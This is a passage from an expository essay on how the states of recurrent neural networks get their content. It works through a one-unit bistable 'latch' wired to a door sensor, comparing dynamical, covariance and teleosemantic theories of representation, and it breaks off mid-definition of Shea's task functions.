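# What the states of a recurrent network represent: dynamical and covariance accounts of content

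## Recurrent networks, attractors and the question of content

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that feeds its activity back into itself, so its response to an input depends partly on what came before. Researchers proposed such networks in the 1980s for modelling sequences, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model brain circuits, where neurons also form loops. The hidden state of a recurrent network is the list of its internal activation values at one time step. Researchers say, often in passing, that a hidden state represents something, such as the direction a rat is heading, the language a reply should be in, or whether a door is open.

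If someone says that a state of a network without loops represents something, an obvious place to look for what makes the claim true is the input the network is currently processing. A recurrent network's state depends as much on its history and connections as on its present input, and it can persist long after the thing it supposedly represents has gone. Philosophers have several theories of representation, and applying them to the same state can lead to different conclusions. Comparing them requires a few definitions from dynamical systems theory and one very small network.

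### State, input and feedback

The general form of a recurrent network is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t+1)).

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t, x(t+1) is the next input, and F is the function determined by the network's connection weights. Training adjusts the weights, but afterwards F is normally fixed and only h changes. A feedforward network has no h(t) on the right-hand side. It computes its output from the current input alone, so the same input always produces the same output.

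The contrast between recurrent and feedforward networks is not completely sharp, because one can rewrite a recurrent network that runs for ten steps as a feedforward network with ten copies of the same units, one per step. But this works only for a number of steps chosen in advance. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, point out that a network without feedback, even one with built-in delays, cannot store a bit of information indefinitely, because every input eventually falls outside the period its delays cover. With feedback, how long the information lasts depends on the weights and on the inputs that arrive in the meantime.

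### Where transformers fit, and what is in use in 2026

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is feedforward within a token (a word or piece of a word). Activation passes once up through the layers, and at the top the model picks the next token. That token then goes back in at the bottom, forming a loop through the model's own output. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent*, a 2024 paper on recurrence in language models, distinguishes recurrent models, which pass their hidden state on to the next step, from autoregressive models, which pass on only the tokens they have produced. One difference is bandwidth, since choosing a single token from a fixed vocabulary discards most of what was in the hidden state.

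A transformer does keep something besides its tokens. It stores intermediate results for every earlier position in a key-value cache, which it consults at each new step. Because the cache carries information forward, *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes the transformer as a kind of recurrent network. But information in the cache flows only from shallower layers to deeper ones, a restriction central to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026). If the model computes a result at layer 20, the lower layers cannot use it when processing the next token. A state that needs updating at every step must therefore move to deeper and deeper layers, until there are none left.

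Mozer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a guessing game. Someone asks Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer each guess only with "higher" or "lower". The model answers "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which leaves no possible number. Its earlier answers were all available, so it could have stayed consistent even without a secret number, but it did not reliably keep track of the range those answers left open. Mozer and colleagues add that other models may have been trained to avoid this particular failure, so the example illustrates the architecture's difficulty better than it measures current performance.

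Recurrence in the stricter sense is still common again. Many current language models are hybrids, which combine attention layers (the transformer's lookup mechanism) with recurrent layers that compress the past into a state of fixed size. Jamba alternates the two kinds, while Falcon-H1 runs attention and a Mamba-type recurrent layer side by side. Qwen3.5 uses three recurrent layers for each attention layer. Its recurrent layers are of the Gated DeltaNet type, which stores its running memory as a matrix of numbers. *M²RNN* (2026), which proposes a new nonlinear recurrent layer, describes a ratio of one attention layer to seven recurrent layers as common practice in production models. Recurrent layers make these models more efficient because a fixed-size state replaces a cache that grows with the text, as *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains.

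Other designs feed a transformer's activity back into it. Mozer and colleagues distinguish looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, from blockwise-recurrent ones, which process a stretch of text in parallel and then pass a state to the next stretch. Latent-thought models feed a hidden state back in, perhaps several times, before they take the next token. Looped transformers are the least recurrent of these in the sense of the equation above, because their extra passes add depth but do not by themselves carry a state forward indefinitely. LSTM and GRU networks, which predate the transformer, also remain in use, for instance as points of comparison in *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark for language-model architectures.

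Researchers do not yet know what the recurrent part of a hybrid language model carries. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another and ran a single query through the combination. Each text contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the value from the first text in the language specified in the second. Their claim concerns what each part causes in the output, and they leave open what it encodes, including whether the recurrent state represents the language.

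### Fixed points, attractors and basins

When the input x is constant, a fixed point is a state h that the network maps to itself, so that h = F(h, x). Fixed points can be stable or unstable. A pencil balanced on its tip is at an unstable fixed point, because it could in principle stay there but the slightest push would topple it.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the network returns after small disturbances. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines it a little more strictly, as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest case is a stable fixed point. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the network settles into it. These definitions hold the input constant, so the same network may have different attractors under different inputs.

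Some attractors are larger than a point. In a line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points draws in nearby states, and the network can rest anywhere along it. For example, suppose two units each adopt the average of their two current values at every step. If both start at 0.3, they stay there. If an input then raises the first to 0.5, both move to 0.4. The pair has returned to the line on which the two values are equal, but at a different point. Line attractors are therefore suited to holding a graded quantity. They are also delicate because, as Khona and Fiete note, feedback must exactly cancel the natural decay of activity. A linear unit that retains 99% of its value per step loses half of the stored quantity in 69 steps. Other attractors include ring attractors, which suit quantities such as compass direction, and limit cycles, which are repeating loops of states.

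A network is multistable if it has more than one attractor under the same input. The attractor it settles into depends on its initial state, so a past event can have a lasting effect on the network's activity. According to Khona and Fiete, the general mechanism in neural circuits is strong positive feedback, which counteracts decay and sustains certain patterns of activity.

There is some evidence for this in animals. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment by Wills and colleagues on place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular location. The rats first got used to a square and a circular enclosure, and in four of six animals the cells fired in clearly different patterns in the two. The experimenters then put the rats in a series of octagonal enclosures running from nearly square to nearly circular.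 The firing switched abruptly from one pattern to the other, as one would expect if two basins met somewhere in the middle. Leutgeb and colleagues, using a similar procedure, found more gradual changes, so the hippocampus may not always work this way.

### The latch

The smallest multistable recurrent network has a single unit. Here is one, called the latch from now on:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t+1)).

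The unit doubles its current value, adds the input and applies the function tanh, which squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Except for the feedback weight, set here to 2, this is the neuron Bengio and colleagues used to study what they called "information latching", the long-term storage of definite bits of information in a network's state.

With no input, the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0 and approximately ±0.9575. Their stability depends on the slope of tanh(2h). At the outer two points the slope is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small disturbance doubles. The latch therefore has two attractors, an upper and a lower state. It converges to the one with the same sign as its starting value, and 0 is the boundary between the basins.

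If the latch starts in the lower state and receives an input x for one step only, its next value is tanh(−1.915 + x), which is positive exactly when x exceeds about 1.915. A pulse above that size puts the latch into the upper basin, and the feedback then moves it to the upper state. The table shows two runs, one with a pulse of 2.5 and the other with a pulse of 1.8.

| Step | Input, first run | h, first run | Input, second run | h, second run |
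|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.958 | – | −0.958 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.526 | 1.8 | −0.115 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.783 | 0 | −0.225 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.916 | 0 | −0.422 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.950 | 0 | −0.688 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.956 | 0 | −0.880 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.957 | 0 | −0.943 |

The weaker pulse moves the latch most of the way to the boundary, and then the latch slides back. Two such pulses in a row would flip it. Even two consecutive pulses of 1.3 flip it, though neither would alone, because the second arrives before the state has recovered from the first.

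A constant input has a much lower threshold because it acts at every step and also moves the fixed points. Under a constant input of 0.5, the lower attractor sits at about −0.80 and the unstable point moves down from 0 to about −0.585. The lower basin is narrower, but a latch that starts in the lower state stays low. At an input of about 0.533, the two points meet at −0.707 and disappear, and above that input only the upper attractor remains. These values come from setting the slope 2(1 − h²) equal to 1 and solving h = tanh(2h + x) for x. A constant input of 0.6 carries the latch from the lower state across zero in twelve steps.

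Such a disappearance is a bifurcation, a change in the number or kind of attractors as some quantity varies. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) includes the equivalent diagram for a single unit with a feedback weight of 5.0, varying a constant term instead of the input. That diagram also has two attractors over a middle range of values and only one outside it.

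The latch has two stable states to flip between only when the feedback weight w is above 1. At 1 or below, the curve tanh(wh) meets the line h only at 0, so every trace of a pulse fades. With a weight of 0.5, a starting value of 0.9575 drops to 0.11 in three steps. Just above 1, the latch works but is fragile. At a weight of 1.25, the stable states are at about ±0.71, and a constant input of 0.08 is enough to remove one of them. Bengio and colleagues state the general result that the input needed to remove a state grows with the weight.

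They also note that the robustness depends on the nonlinearity, here tanh. This matters for the hybrids because, in the Gated DeltaNet and Mamba families, the next state is a linear function of the current one for any given input. Under constant input, such a layer can have no fixed points, one, or a continuous family of them, but never two separate ones with a boundary between them. It can retain a value by letting it decay very slowly, but it cannot pull a disturbed value back to one of two settings. The whole model has nonlinearities elsewhere and feeds its output back in as input, so this limitation of the layer is little evidence about what the model can do.

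The latch keeps one bit. A pulse of 2.5 takes it to 0.526 at first and a pulse of 4 takes it to 0.970, but after six steps the two runs differ by less than 0.001. Whatever the upper state is about, it carries no record of how strong the pulse was or when it came. Bengio and colleagues trace a well-known training problem to this loss of information. If the settled state hardly depends on the details of earlier states, the error signal that training sends backwards through time becomes very small.

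### What the upper state might be about

The latch can be connected to a door sensor and a lamp in the porter's office. The sensor sends a pulse of +2.5 when the door opens, a pulse of −2.5 when it closes, and nothing otherwise. The lamp is lit whenever h is above 0. When the door opens, the latch goes to its upper state and stays there, so the lamp stays on.

One natural answer is that the upper state is about the open door. Another is that it is about the last strong pulse, which was positive, since the latch is connected to the door only through the wire. A third is that it is about nothing. On this view, the state is a physical condition with causes and effects, and only the porter interprets it as being about a door.

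Technical writing on latches tends to pass quickly over the question of content. Bengio and Frasconi, in *Credit Assignment through Time*, explain that a network stores a bit by confining its state to a region, usually a basin, so that one can later "interpret" the state as inside or outside that region. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) likewise describes a bistable system as storing one bit by which basin it is in, such as which of two inputs it received or which of two decisions it made. The mathematics is the same in both examples, although an input and a decision are quite different things for a state to represent.

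Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational item that does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle is about and so what would make it accurate or inaccurate. The word "representation" is used for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find the same confusion in current research on neural networks, where "feature" sometimes means a part of the model and sometimes a property of the input. In the latch, the vehicle might be the exact value 0.9575, or it might be any value above 0, since the lamp responds only to whether the value is above 0. Even once the vehicle is identified, determining its content requires what Williams and colleagues call a theory of content, an account of what makes a vehicle represent, say, cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things.

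A state that has content can misrepresent, meaning that its content can fail to fit the actual situation. A stone on the doorstep has no content, so it cannot misrepresent the door. The three answers about the latch have different implications once something malfunctions.

Suppose the door is shut and static in the cable produces a pulse of +2.5. The latch goes up and the lamp lights. If the upper state is about the open door, it is a misrepresentation. If it is about the last strong pulse, it is accurate, because that pulse was positive. Next, suppose a damaged wire leaks a steady 0.6 for twelve steps. The latch goes up again, this time without a strong pulse, and the state is wrong on both readings. Finally, suppose the door opens and the sensor's battery dies before the door shuts. Nothing in the latch changes when the door shuts, yet on the first reading the state becomes inaccurate at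 that moment, while on the second it remains accurate throughout. On the third reading the state is never in error, even when the lamp misleads the porter.

Once the disturbance is over, the latch in every one of these cases stays near 0.9575 until it receives a sufficiently large negative input. So if there is a fact about which reading is right, the value of h after the disturbance cannot determine it. There are three main families of view about what does.

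On a covariance account, a state's content is whatever the state reliably correlates with, or whatever reliably causes it. On a teleosemantic account, the content comes from the function that the state was selected or trained to serve. A dynamical account explains the state's role by how the whole network changes over time, including its attractors and the inputs that move it between them. Some dynamical theorists derive content from this pattern of change, while others hold that the explanation is complete without content.

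These families do not exactly match the three answers. The upper state correlates with the open door but correlates better with the last strong pulse, so a covariance account needs a further reason for choosing the door as the content. A teleosemantic account can more easily justify that choice, provided that someone built or trained the latch to keep track of the door. A dynamical account can describe every step in the table without mentioning a door, and its defenders and critics may disagree about whether this is a strength or the problem with the account.

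## Covariance accounts: content from correlation and causation

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer reading about temperature, because in each case one varies reliably with the other. Covariance accounts are attempts to explain content in general this way. On such an account, if the latch's upper state is about the open door, that is because the latch goes up when the door opens and down when it shuts. Neuroscientists often make a similar assumption when they look for the stimulus that makes a neuron fire most strongly and describe the neuron as representing it. It is hard to specify how reliable the connection has to be, and which of the many things that vary with a state it represents.

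### Dretske's condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known definition in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A signal r carries the information that s is F, given background knowledge k, when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* describes a signal's content as the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. To carry that content, the signal must make the condition certain, and the condition must not have been certain already.

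Let r be the state in which the latch is up. If k includes the facts that the cable is free of static, the wire is sound and the battery works, then r makes it certain that the door is open. Without those assumptions, the probability drops below 1, perhaps only to 0.99, and the latch no longer carries the information that the door is open. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, considered requiring a probability of 1 a mistake, but not one that ruined the general plan. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, add that few states in nature, if any, make another state certain.

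The condition also does not allow for error. A state can carry the information that the door is open only if the door is open. When static flips the latch, the upper state carries no information about the door, rather than false information. Dretske's solution was a learning period. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of that period, and it can later occur when that thing is absent.

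Suppose an installer tests the latch for a week, which serves as the learning period, and only the door flips it. If static flips it in the second week, the latch misrepresents. But static would also have flipped it in the first week if there had been any, and it is hard to see why the latch's content should depend on whether static happened to occur that week. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that the original difficulties reappear within the learning period. Dretske himself later appealed to a state's function.

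### Mutual information and the highest dependence

Later covariance theories replace certainty with a comparison of degrees. Their usual measure is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It is the average number of bits by which learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If the variables are independent, every ratio is 1 and the total is 0. If two variables each take two values equally often and always match, the total is 1 bit.

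Suppose the door is open half the time, and the latch matches it 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Each matching combination (up and open, down and shut) then has a probability of 0.45, and each mismatch has a probability of 0.05. The mutual information between latch and door is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. If the latch also matches the sign of the last strong pulse 97% of the time, again with equal base rates and symmetric errors, it carries about 0.81 bits about the sign.

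Marius Usher's theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) uses two comparisons. State R represents item S if S makes R more probable than any other item does, and if R makes S more probable than any other state does. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the second comparison with a brain state that responds to mammals in general. Dogs may trigger this state more reliably than anything else does, but it doesn't represent dogs if another state is better evidence of a dog. Usher also requires a causal connection between the item and the state. Error is possible because something other than the item a state represents can occasionally cause that state. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats such errors as a normal product of noisy categorisation that can occur without any part of the system malfunctioning.

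Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, holds that a state's referent is the causally related thing with which it has the highest statistical dependence. He applies this once over all stimulus conditions, to find what a neuron means in general, and once under present conditions, to find what it refers to now. A misrepresentation is a mismatch between the two. His example is a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly called H1. Over all conditions, H1 depends most on horizontal velocity in the visual field. If an experimenter flashes several stationary stimuli in quick succession, H1 fires as if something had moved. It then refers to the flashes but still means that there is a certain velocity. (Eliasmith's full notion of content also includes how the system goes on to use the state.)

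Both theories tie content to what a system does now. Usher cites an experiment by Freedman and colleagues, who trained monkeys to sort pictures into cats and dogs and then to sort them by a different feature. Some prefrontal cells that had responded to cats later responded to animals with long legs, and on Usher's theory they then represented long-legged animals. In the same way, if the porter moved the sensor from the door to a window, the latch's upper state would then be about the window.

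The theories can also handle states that are usually wrong. Eliasmith considers a bird with an alarm state for cats. Suppose a cat is present 1% of the time, and the alarm occurs 90% of the time when a cat is present and 20% of the time when one is not. Then about 96% of alarms are false. But the presence of a cat makes an alarm more than four times as likely as it is overall, while the absence of one makes it slightly less likely. Eliasmith proves that, however rare cats are, the alarm depends more on their presence than on their absence as long as it is more likely when a cat is present than when one is not.

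Artiga and Sebastián reply with a case of mimicry. The dronefly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid both. As mimics become more common, looking like a bee protects bees less, and bees might evolve away from the shared appearance until droneflies trigger the predator's avoidance state more reliably than bees do. The state would then represent droneflies, which would leave the predator's refusal to eat them unexplained. Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on these theories, killing some bees could change the content of an animal's state. That objection applies to average mutual information, which depends on how common each insect is. It is weaker against Usher's first comparison, which doesn't use those frequencies, but the mimicry case doesn't depend on this objection.

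Usher's second comparison gives an odd result when two things track the same object. If the porter connects two latches to the door, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 89%, only the better one represents the door. Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about visual and auditory networks that both track a moving object. Such redundancy is common in brains, and it is useful because both networks represent the same thing.

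### The distance problem

On Eliasmith's rule as stated so far, the latch's upper state doesn't refer to the door, because it carries more information about the last strong pulse (0.81 bits) than about the door (0.53 bits). More generally, if the door affects the latch only through the pulses, the data-processing inequality implies that the latch cannot carry more information about the door than about the history of pulses. Any noise between door and cable will normally make it carry less. The figures here would result if the last strong pulse matched the door about 92.6% of the time and the errors in the two links were independent.

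Any causal chain raises the same difficulty. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina lie between a dog and the brain state it produces. Covariance tends to favour whichever cause is nearest to the brain state. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of neurons in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds selectively to faces. These neurons probably depend more strongly on earlier activity in the thalamus than on faces, yet nobody thinks they represent the thalamus.

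Requiring a causal connection rules out some unwanted candidates. Two people looking at the same cat might have brain states that match each other better than either matches the cat. Eliasmith excludes the other person's brain state because no energy passes between the two brains. But he allows energy to flow in either direction, so that a motor command can refer to the movement it produces. This creates a problem for the latch, because the two conditions given so far imply that its upper state refers to the lamp's being on. Energy passes from the latch to the lamp, and the lamp matches the latch 100% of the time. At equal base rates, the upper state therefore carries a full bit about the lamp, more than about the pulse or the door.

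Eliasmith recognises that the highest dependence will usually be with something nearby in the nervous system, so he adds a third condition, that a referent must not fall under the computational description that accounts for the dependence. His example is a circuit that predicts the feedback the brain will receive from a moving arm. The circuit's output depends most on the feedback signal, but the relation between the two is part of the brain's computation, so the referent is the arm's position.

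The pulse appears as x in the latch's equation, so this condition may exclude it, but the lamp is outside the equation, just as the arm is outside the nervous system. Even without the lamp, the door is probably not the next best candidate. If the sensor works by a magnet, the latch will follow the distance between magnet and sensor more closely. Artiga and Sebastián object that the condition is too weak, since it lets in external intermediaries such as light, and too strong, since some brain states do represent other brain states. They also find it circular, because many theorists define computation as operations on representations, so one would need to know which states are representations before applying the condition.

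Eliasmith gives further reasons why a "dog" state refers to the dog and not to the light reflected from it. No particular photon can be the referent, because the neurons keep firing after the photon is gone. The set of all photons that ever bounced off the dog is a much more complicated candidate for the referent than the dog itself. Dogs also bark and smell, so light accounts for only part of the dependence between the state and the dog. Finally, the system goes on to treat the referent as vicious, which makes sense for a dog but not for photons.

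These replies help less with the latch. The pulse lasts only one step, but the fact that the last strong pulse was positive remains true until the next strong pulse, and it is no harder to describe than the fact that the door is open. The latch also has only one source of input. The porter's use of the lamp could favour the door as the content, but that reason does not come from covariance.

### The disjunction problem

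In poor light, a horse may trigger the brain state that dogs usually trigger. If a state is about whatever causes it, then this one is about dogs or poorly lit horses, and its response to the horse is not an error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren argue that it applies equally to the internal states of machine-learning models. It also applies to the latch, because "the door is open, or static has flipped the latch since the door last shut" fits the upper state better than "the door is open". Adding every other source of error to the description improves the fit until nothing counts as an error.

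Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence, which he proposed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. A horse that looks like a dog can trigger the "dog" state, but only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering the state, the horse would stop too. If the perceiver had better eyesight, horses would no longer trigger it, but dogs still would. The horse connection therefore depends on the dog connection and not the other way round, which makes the state about dogs.

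In the latch, static doesn't depend on the door in this way. Static in the cable still flips the latch if someone removes the door sensor, and the door still flips it if someone shields the cable. Asymmetric dependence therefore doesn't select the door. It doesn't select the strong pulse that both produce either, because a damaged wire leaking a steady 0.6 also flips the latch, and neither the pulse's effect nor the leak's depends on the other. Capping every input at 1 would stop a pulse of 2.5 from flipping the latch, but the leak would still flip it. Raising the feedback weight from 2 to 2.3 would stop the leak from flipping it, because the leak would have to exceed about 0.75, but the pulse would still work. Asymmetric dependence may do better with brains, in which mistakes often do arise because something resembles the right thing.

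Eliasmith answers the disjunction problem with his two applications of statistical dependence. A cat may cause the "dog" state on one occasion, but over all conditions cats have the highest statistical dependence with the "cat" state. Narrowing the disjunction to "dog or this cat in this light" doesn't save it, because a candidate that includes particular conditions is not eligible for a comparison over all conditions. This answer requires the system to have another state for whatever causes the error, and the latch, which has only two states, has none for static.

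Eliasmith accepts that a system that cannot tell two things apart makes no error by its own standard when it confuses them. Someone who calls every cat a dog, for example, is wrong only by other people's standard. On that view, a latch flipped by static is wrong only by the porter's standard. This is consistent, but it is close to the view that the upper state is about a door only because the porter interprets it that way.

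Others have tried to solve the problem while keeping content statistical. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, require only that a belief and its content be positively correlated, which allows for error. They then identify circumstances in which natural selection favours a belief with the content X over one with the content X-or-Y. This appeal to natural selection, like the appeal to use, adds something besides correlation. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, proposes another information-theoretic measure and claims that it avoids both misrepresentation and disjunction problems.

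### What recurrence adds

In a feedforward network, the candidates for a state's content lie along the causal path to the present input. A recurrent network adds candidates from the past. Applying its equation repeatedly gives

h(t) = F(…F(F(h(0), x(1)), x(2))…, x(t)).

The state depends on the starting state and on every input since, so it covaries with many properties of that history, some of them equally well. If the latch starts low, the door starts shut, and everything works, strong pulses alternate between positive and negative. The latch is then up exactly when the last strong pulse was positive, and also exactly when the number of strong pulses so far is odd. In any record of ordinary use, the upper state carries the same information about both properties. Sending two strong positive pulses in a row separates the two properties, because the latch is still up but the number of pulses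 is even.

The answer therefore depends on which input histories one includes. Eliasmith's phrase "all stimulus conditions" covers unusual histories, but he largely leaves the question of what counts as a stimulus condition to the sciences. Usher suggests measuring in a neutral context, assuming that circumstances favouring different candidates balance out. Neither says how often double pulses should occur in the neutral context for a door latch.

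The result is worse if candidate contents can include every possible history. One candidate is then the property of having had a starting state and a series of inputs that together leave the latch above 0. The upper state occurs exactly when this property holds, so no other candidate can do better. The property covers histories with open doors, static, leaking wires and two successive pulses of 1.3. If it were the content of the upper state, the state could never be wrong. Choosing the content with the highest dependence therefore produces the disjunction problem in its most extreme form. Excluding the property because it is defined by the computation helps little, since one could replace it with a list of outside events that have the same effect.

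The starting state creates a separate difficulty. Suppose a power cut resets the latch to 0.01 while the door is shut. With no input, the latch climbs to 0.956 in ten steps. A second latch, reset to −0.01, goes down. Both have received the same inputs since the reset, so those inputs cannot explain the difference between them.

### Networks that forget their starting state

A covariance theorist's best reply is that many recurrent networks forget where they started. If two copies of such a network begin in different states and receive the same inputs, their states converge. This is the echo state property, a term from reservoir computing, in which researchers typically leave a network's recurrent weights fixed and train only its output. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026), in *Smooth embeddings in contracting recurrent networks driven by regular dynamics*, use a strict version. It requires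 a bounded region of states that the network never leaves under the allowed inputs, and a number ρ such that everywhere in that region

‖∂F/∂h‖ ≤ ρ < 1.

The left-hand side is the largest factor by which one step can stretch a small difference between states. If the region also contains the straight line between any two of its points, each step reduces the distance between the two copies to at most ρ times what it was, and the network is called contracting. With ρ at 0.95, at most 0.6% of the initial distance remains after 100 steps. Because the slope of tanh is never more than 1, a tanh network contracts if its recurrent weight matrix shrinks every vector by at least some fixed proportion.

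Strict contraction is sufficient for forgetting but not necessary. Suppose one unit passes its value to a second through a weight of 5, and neither has any other recurrent connection. The weight amplifies differences in the first unit's value, but after two steps neither unit's value depends on the starting values.

Under the strict condition, the network's state becomes a function of its input history. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella also report the stronger result that, when the inputs come from observing a suitable external system, such as something rotating steadily, the network's state approaches a unique function of that system's current state. One can also approximate the network's state from the last L inputs, with an error that shrinks in proportion to ρ^L. The starting state is therefore no longer a candidate for what the network's state represents, and inputs from long ago have very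 little effect.

The latch doesn't have the property, because with no input, a copy that starts in the upper state and one that starts in the lower state never converge. The latch contracts near either attractor, but not at the boundary between the basins. A latch with a feedback weight below 1 would have the property, but it could not store a bit. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella note that their framework excludes multistability in general, including the perceptual switches people experience with ambiguous pictures. They consider contraction plausible for early sensory areas and unlikely for prefrontal cortex, where activity can persist without input.

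The failure affects the probabilities too. Estimating mutual information from one long recording assumes that the recording samples the possible conditions in the right proportions, an assumption called ergodicity. If a latch receives only weak, isolated pulses, it stays on the side where it started, so its sign is constant throughout the recording and carries no information about anything. A recording from a latch that started on the other side would show the opposite sign throughout. Isaac (2018) suggests that possible violations of ergodicity could help explain misrepresentation, in which case they would be useful to the covariance theorist as well as a problem.

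A strong pulse restores the dependence on input. After a pulse of 2.5, the copies that were in the lower and upper states are both in the upper basin, and by the sixth step they are almost identical. Any single pulse above 2 makes the next value positive, whatever the latch's previous value between −1 and 1. From then on, the side the latch is on depends only on the inputs since the pulse began. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella mention a weaker, input-dependent form of the echo state property, which requires forgetting only under a certain class of inputs. A latch that regularly receives strong pulses forgets in this way. But no fixed number of recent inputs determines its state, because the door may stay open for a minute or a month.

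This reply deals with the starting state but not with which function of the input history the state represents. The last strong pulse and the odd number of pulses still fit the ordinary record equally well, and the door is still further away than the cable.

Even the most favourable case has this problem. Suppose a contracting network receives a signal from a hand that turns by the same irrational fraction of a full circle at every step. According to O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella, networks with at least three units typically develop a smooth one-to-one correspondence between their states and the positions of the hand. But the hand's present position fixes where it was five steps ago and where it will be five steps from now, so the state covaries perfectly with all three positions. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella conclude that such a state represents a stretch of history and not the present stimulus.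 Their theorems show that the state depends on that history, but a state that does so could be about the past, the present or the future.

Contraction also does not show that a state represents anything. Artiga and Sebastián argue that covariance theories cannot determine whether it does, because nearly every state carries information about its causes and effects. For example, a puddle that loses a tenth of its water every hour and gains whatever rain falls has the echo state property, because two such puddles of different depths converge under the same rain. Its depth is therefore a function of recent rainfall. If covariance with the input history were enough for content, the puddle would represent that rainfall.

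## Teleosemantic accounts: content from function

Teleosemantic accounts explain error in representation by deriving a state's content from its function, which the state keeps even when it fails to perform it. A heart that has stopped pumping blood still has the function of pumping it, because natural selection favoured hearts for having that effect. Similarly, if the latch's upper state has the function of occurring when the door is open, the state is false when static flips the latch up while the door is shut. Its content is still "the door is open", not "the door is open or there has been static", because occurring in response to static was never its function.

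Something can have a function that it rarely fulfils. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of sperm, which have the function of fertilising an egg although very few ever do. An alarm state can therefore be about cats even if it is usually false. Teleosemantic theorists disagree about whether content depends on the success of whatever uses the state or on what the state has the function of indicating.

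### Success and indication

For the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a state's content depends on its user, which she calls the consumer. The content is the condition under which the behaviour the state prompts in the consumer succeeds, where success means having the effects that led to survival and reproduction in the past. Shea illustrates this with honeybees. A returning bee dances, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that match the dance. Suppose two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun. Past flights of this kind helped the hive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there. Gravity also had to stay constant, but Millikan uses the least detailed explanation of why this particular behaviour succeeded, which doesn't include gravity.

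Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) instead bases content on what a state indicated while an animal was learning. Suppose an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates a peanut there. The light causes a state in the animal, and that state comes to control the reaching because it indicates a peanut on the right. It thereby acquires the function of indicating one. This account improves on the learning period in Dretske's earlier book, because static that happens to flip the latch during the first week doesn't affect the latch's content. The static is no part of why the latch came to control anything.

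Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) defends a related view, that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The usual test case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. For Millikan, the state that triggers the snap represents food, because snapping succeeds only if there is food. For Neander, it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to such things.

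The accounts can also differ about what the latch represents. Suppose a security firm wires its buildings at random and each year copies the wiring of the buildings with the fewest thefts. The latch, sensor and lamp spread because porters walk to the door when the lamp lights and occasionally surprise a thief, though only one opening in fifty involves one. On Millikan's account, the upper state is about a thief at the door, because the porter's walk helps the wiring spread only when there is one. On Dretske's, it is about the open door, because a state can acquire the function of indicating only something that it did indicate, and the latch never reliably indicated thieves. On Neander's, it is also about the open door, because the sensor and latch respond in the same way whoever opens it. When the postman comes in, the state is therefore false on Millikan's account and true on the other two.

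The indicator versions still have to explain why the state is about the door and not the pulse. Neander answers that if a system has the function of responding to a nearby thing as a means of responding to a more distant one, it represents the more distant one. The latch responds to pulses as a means of responding to the door, not the other way round, so its state represents the door.

Millikan's version has its own problem with recurrent networks because it requires an identifiable consumer. The latch's state affects the lamp, but it also affects the latch's own next state through the feedback weight. In a larger recurrent network, a hidden state is used in large part to compute the next one. Shea doubts that one can define success without circularity when the consumer's outputs are also representations, and he points out that brains are full of loops and cross-connections that make consumers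 hard to identify.

### Shea's task functions

Shea's own account does without consumers. It has two parts, an account of what a system's tasks are and an account of how its internal states help it perform them. An output F is a task function of a system S if

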